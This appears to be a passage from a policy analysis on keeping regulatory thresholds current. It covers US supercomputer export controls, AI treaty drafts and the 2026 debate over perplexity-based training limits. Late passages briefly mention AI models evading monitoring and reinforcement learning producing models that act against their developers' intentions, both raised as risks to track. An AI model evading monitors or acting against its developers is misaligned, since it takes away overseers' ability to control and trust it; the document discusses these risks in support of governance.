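Those computer controls also show what frequent revision can achieve. The GAO counted five presidential changes to them between 1993 and August 2000, and presidents raised the thresholds twice more by January 2002. From 1996 the thresholds varied by country. Exporters needed no licence for most of Western Europe and Japan, and sales to countries such as Iran and Iraq were essentially banned. For the two groups in between, the table gives the levels, in Mtops, above which exporters needed a licence. The middle group covered parts of Asia, Africa, Latin America and Central and Eastern Europe. The stricter group included China, Russia, India and Israel.

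| Change | Middle group | Stricter group, military buyers | Stricter group, civilian buyers |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 1996 | 10,000 | 2,000 | 7,000 |
| July 1999 | 20,000 | 6,500 | 12,300 |
| February 2000 | 33,000 | 12,500 | 20,000 |
| August 2000 | 45,000 | 28,000 | 28,000 |
| January 2001 | – | 85,000 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | – | 190,000 | 190,000 |

For military buyers in the stricter group, the threshold rose 95-fold in six years, more than doubling each year on average, even though Congress had six months to review some of the changes. So one government acting alone can keep up with a fast-moving market if it wants to.

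The Clinton administration defended the increases partly by arguing that buyers could always get computers from other countries, according to The Register (2001). In reports to Congress, the President added that military projects needed more than hardware, that most countries could not make good military use of such machines, and that the United States had to keep its lead in making processors. The Bush administration justified the 2002 increase by predicting that machines with 32 Intel processors would flood the market early that year, according to IT World Canada's news story *GAO*.

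The GAO found these justifications inadequate each time, mainly because they did not explain which military uses the limits were meant to prevent. The 1995 study by Goodman and colleagues had identified uses of great importance to national security at 20,000 Mtops and above, and called for strict control of them. By August 2000 a military buyer in Russia or China could get a 28,000-Mtops computer without a licence, more powerful than the 21,000-Mtops machine submarine designers were using. The President conceded in his 1999 report that the newly freed range included uses that would need control if the computers were less widely available.

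The GAO also objected that officials had relied on manufacturers' forecasts of their next mass-market processors instead of actual sales. This criticism is less convincing, because only forecasts can keep revisions from lagging behind a market that moves this fast. But officials were unwise to take those forecasts from the companies that wanted the controls relaxed.

Raising the threshold did not address linked computers. By May 1999 the Commerce Department's technical advisory committee knew of clusters, built from readily available parts, that reached about 70,000 Mtops, two and a half times the limit set in August 2000. Lawrence Livermore, a nuclear weapons laboratory, warned that ignoring clusters gave "a false sense of security". Officials at Los Alamos thought clusters were easier to build than to run, because users had to do by hand much of what a vendor's software normally does. But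 the necessary skills existed in China and India, and an Indian facility on the American list of risky buyers was advertising its own cluster design.

Government experts and industry representatives told the GAO that Mtops had become an outdated and invalid measure. The advisory committee had examined three alternatives, none of which solved the problem of clusters. The GAO recommended an expert panel. Commerce and Defense at first called this unnecessary, but the GAO later recorded the recommendation as implemented. In 2006 the United States replaced Mtops with adjusted peak performance, which is based on 64-bit floating-point operations and weighted by processor type.

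Frequent revision kept the controls from burdening ordinary trade, but they also needed a better measure and a stated purpose to be useful. An AI treaty that promised only regular updates could have the same problem, because its compute threshold would rise with the market while dangerous models became cheaper to train.

### What treaty proposals say about revision

The MIRI draft agreement would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require approval and monitoring for runs above 10^22. Governments could change both numbers during negotiations or after the agreement takes effect. An Executive Council, initially consisting of the United States and China, would govern the agreement, and a technical body would coordinate restrictions and verification. Scher and colleagues deliberately limit the number of parties that must agree to a modification so that governments can revise the agreement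 quickly.

Two governments can probably agree on a number faster than the 48 in the Nuclear Suppliers Group can. But every other country would have to follow limits it had no part in setting, which may make the agreement harder to join. The two governments would also be rivals, each with reason to suspect that the other wanted a change for its own benefit.

The draft also tries to slow the erosion by restricting research into better algorithms. This matters because its ban is set close to existing models. Scher and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train. If the compute needed kept halving every eight months, a permitted run at 10^24 FLOP could match R1 after sixteen months. But research is harder to monitor than chips. The draft relies on measures such as interviews and whistleblowers to detect banned research, and one missed discovery could weaken the compute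 limit everywhere.

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) is more an enforcement plan than a treaty text. It proposes to prevent training runs above a critical compute threshold through licensing, export controls, supply-chain controls and hardware changes, a combination it calls a "Compute Pause Button". Its most relevant feature for revising thresholds is its comparison of several metrics that could trigger a pause, instead of assuming that one is correct. A treaty could go further and let its technical body replace the metric as well as the number, a power that the American computer controls needed by 2000 at the latest.

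### Ways to keep a threshold useful

The remedies deal with different parts of the problem:

| Remedy | What it helps with | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Review on fixed dates | Outdated numbers that nobody has noticed | Does not settle which way to move them |
| Revision by a technical body | Slow political agreement | Experts still need to know the rule's purpose |
| Threshold relative to the largest training run | Over-capture | Frees dangerous capabilities once they are no longer new |
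| Several parameters together | Either failure, depending on how they combine | More to measure and dispute |
| Capability tests | Under-capture | They come after at least some training |
| Rules based on the developer | Burden on small firms | Misses small or new developers |

The Nuclear Suppliers Group has met every year and still overlooked the composite tubes, but when it reviewed every entry, it found dozens of things to change. Scheduled reviews of the whole rule therefore work better than reviews that depend on a government complaining. The group's experts can only make recommendations, though. An AI treaty could let a technical body lower a threshold at once but require a political vote to raise it, because a mistaken increase could let a dangerous model through, which is worse than the paperwork or delay caused by a mistaken reduction. This procedure would suit a treaty meant to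 track danger, but not a reporting law meant to cover only the largest companies.

For such a law, a relative threshold makes more sense, because Kumar and Manning forecast that the number of new models it covers each year will stay fairly steady. But if the threshold is a tenth of the largest run to date, and the largest run grows fivefold a year, the threshold will pass today's largest run in about 17 months. Any company could then repeat that run without coming under the rule, and better algorithms would let it build a more capable model with the same compute.

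Extra parameters reduce under-capture only if meeting any one of them is enough to trigger the control, as in the machine-tool entry. For example, a rule could cover any model that exceeds a compute threshold or does well on a test of dangerous skills. The test would then catch models that better methods had brought below the threshold.

Tests also stop distinguishing between models as the models improve. On MMLU, a well-known benchmark of general knowledge, GPT-3 scored 43.9 per cent in 2020 and GPT-4.1 scored 90.2 per cent in 2025, according to the newsletter Understanding AI. About 6.5 per cent of the questions contain errors, so a score much above 93 per cent is impossible without cheating, and companies have stopped reporting the results. Once every new model passes a test of one dangerous skill, the test still shows that they all need safeguards, but it can't show when a model has become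 dangerous enough to need stricter ones. A scale that outlasts any single benchmark would help. Epoch AI uses its capabilities index to estimate how much progress came from more compute and how much from better software, which is roughly what a regulator would need to know before lowering a compute threshold.

Rules based on the developer avoid these measurement problems. California already applies most of its duties only to companies with revenue above $500 million. Cheaper chips and better algorithms don't directly change a company's revenue, and the largest companies are still usually the first to reach a new capability. But a revenue threshold misses a small company that catches up a year later, and it could miss a government project with no revenue. A rule aimed at an organisation abroad also restricts what it can buy more than what it can do, as the Indian facility showed when it built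 its own cluster despite being on the American list.

### OpenAI's proposal to limit perplexity

In November 2026 OpenAI proposed limits based on a different number. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues for comparing developers by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Pachocki is the company's chief scientist. During pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a large body of text, it gives a probability to each possible next token. If p is the probability that it gave to the token that actually came next, then over N tokens

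log-perplexity = −(1/N) × the sum of ln(p)

Researchers also call log-perplexity the pretraining loss. A lower value is better. A model that always gave the correct token a probability of one half would have a log-perplexity of 0.69.

Perplexity has an advantage over compute because larger training runs and better pretraining methods both lower it. A fixed limit on perplexity would therefore stop a model whichever of the two the developer had used to improve it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes a staff member at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, who considers perplexity much better than compute alone for this reason.

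Pachocki proposes "common limits", based on perplexity and other measurements, that developers would not cross until people could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes a passage that gives one example of such a milestone, a successor to the current monitoring of a model's written reasoning. On 30 November OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, endorsed shared limits in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved and human abilities grew. This is a better reason for raising a threshold than the United States had for computers, where it raised thresholds because the market had already passed them.

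The proposal lacks most of what a treaty would need. It does not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke it (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). Pachocki expects further "transformative capabilities" at a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.7, but does not know what they will be.

Any limit might also need revision soon. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analyse OpenAI's figures for 13 models tested on part of the company's own code. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since, seven times as fast. A limit set 0.05 below the best current model would have lasted more than two years at the old rate but would last less than four months at the new one. Mowshowitz notes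 that the held-out dataset is small, so the acceleration could be partly a measurement artefact, though he doubts it.

Comparing companies' models is harder still, because each company divides text into tokens in its own way. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 700. If one company divides the passage into 1,000 tokens and the other into 1,300, the models' log-perplexities are 0.70 and 0.54. Davidmanheim objects that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, so a simple comparison would make Anthropic's models look much closer to any limit. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead would remove this particular distortion. The nuclear controls have the same problem with machine tools, whose measured accuracy depends on the edition of the test, so the rule names the edition.

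Anthropic replied on 4 December. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's own loss curve and offered to work on shared measures, but argued that loss has three drawbacks as the basis for a limit. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report, sets out the objections.

The most serious problem with a limit on loss is that loss does not reflect gains from reinforcement learning. OpenAI's GPT-4o and its reasoning model o1 had almost the same loss, but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's overall measure of capability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but also a lower score, 137 against 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3. Compute thresholds also understate gains from post-training, but the problem is arguably worse for loss, since compute totals in the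 EU and California at least include post-training.

Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, tried to measure how much progress a limit would miss. Among reasoning models with published weights, capability at a fixed perplexity rose 52 per cent as fast as that of the best models, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 35 to 75 per cent. If the same holds for the leading companies' private models, a limit could at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov doubts that the estimate would carry over directly, because companies under a limit would put more effort into whatever it didn't cover.

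Kaplan expects that shift and considers it dangerous, because reinforcement learning may be more likely to produce models that act against their developers' intentions. Anthropic uses thousands of training environments for this stage and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to recent incidents. Anthropic, like OpenAI, has a commercial interest in which measure the industry adopts, but the comparison between GPT-4.5 and o3 uses a competitor's models and supports the objection well.

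The remaining objection is that a company could easily make its loss look worse without making the model weaker. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives an extreme example: a model that never produced the letter Z would have infinite perplexity but could still be extremely capable. An auditor would notice that trick but might miss a subtler one, or be unable to tell whether an unusual training method counted as cheating. A model with an artificially poor score would have its full abilities from the start, whereas a motor drive limited to 599 hertz runs no faster until somebody removes the limit.

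Kaplan wants developers to track three other things alongside loss: a model's overall capability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research. These are more directly related to the danger than loss or compute, but harder to measure. Larsen and colleagues would still support a limit on perplexity if a reasonable third party judged compliance, and they expect that the industry could correct the limit's faults over time. They worry more that companies would keep discovering better algorithms without using them. If a company then broke the limit, or the industry relaxed it, capabilities could rise very quickly, so they would prefer to limit algorithmic progress as well.
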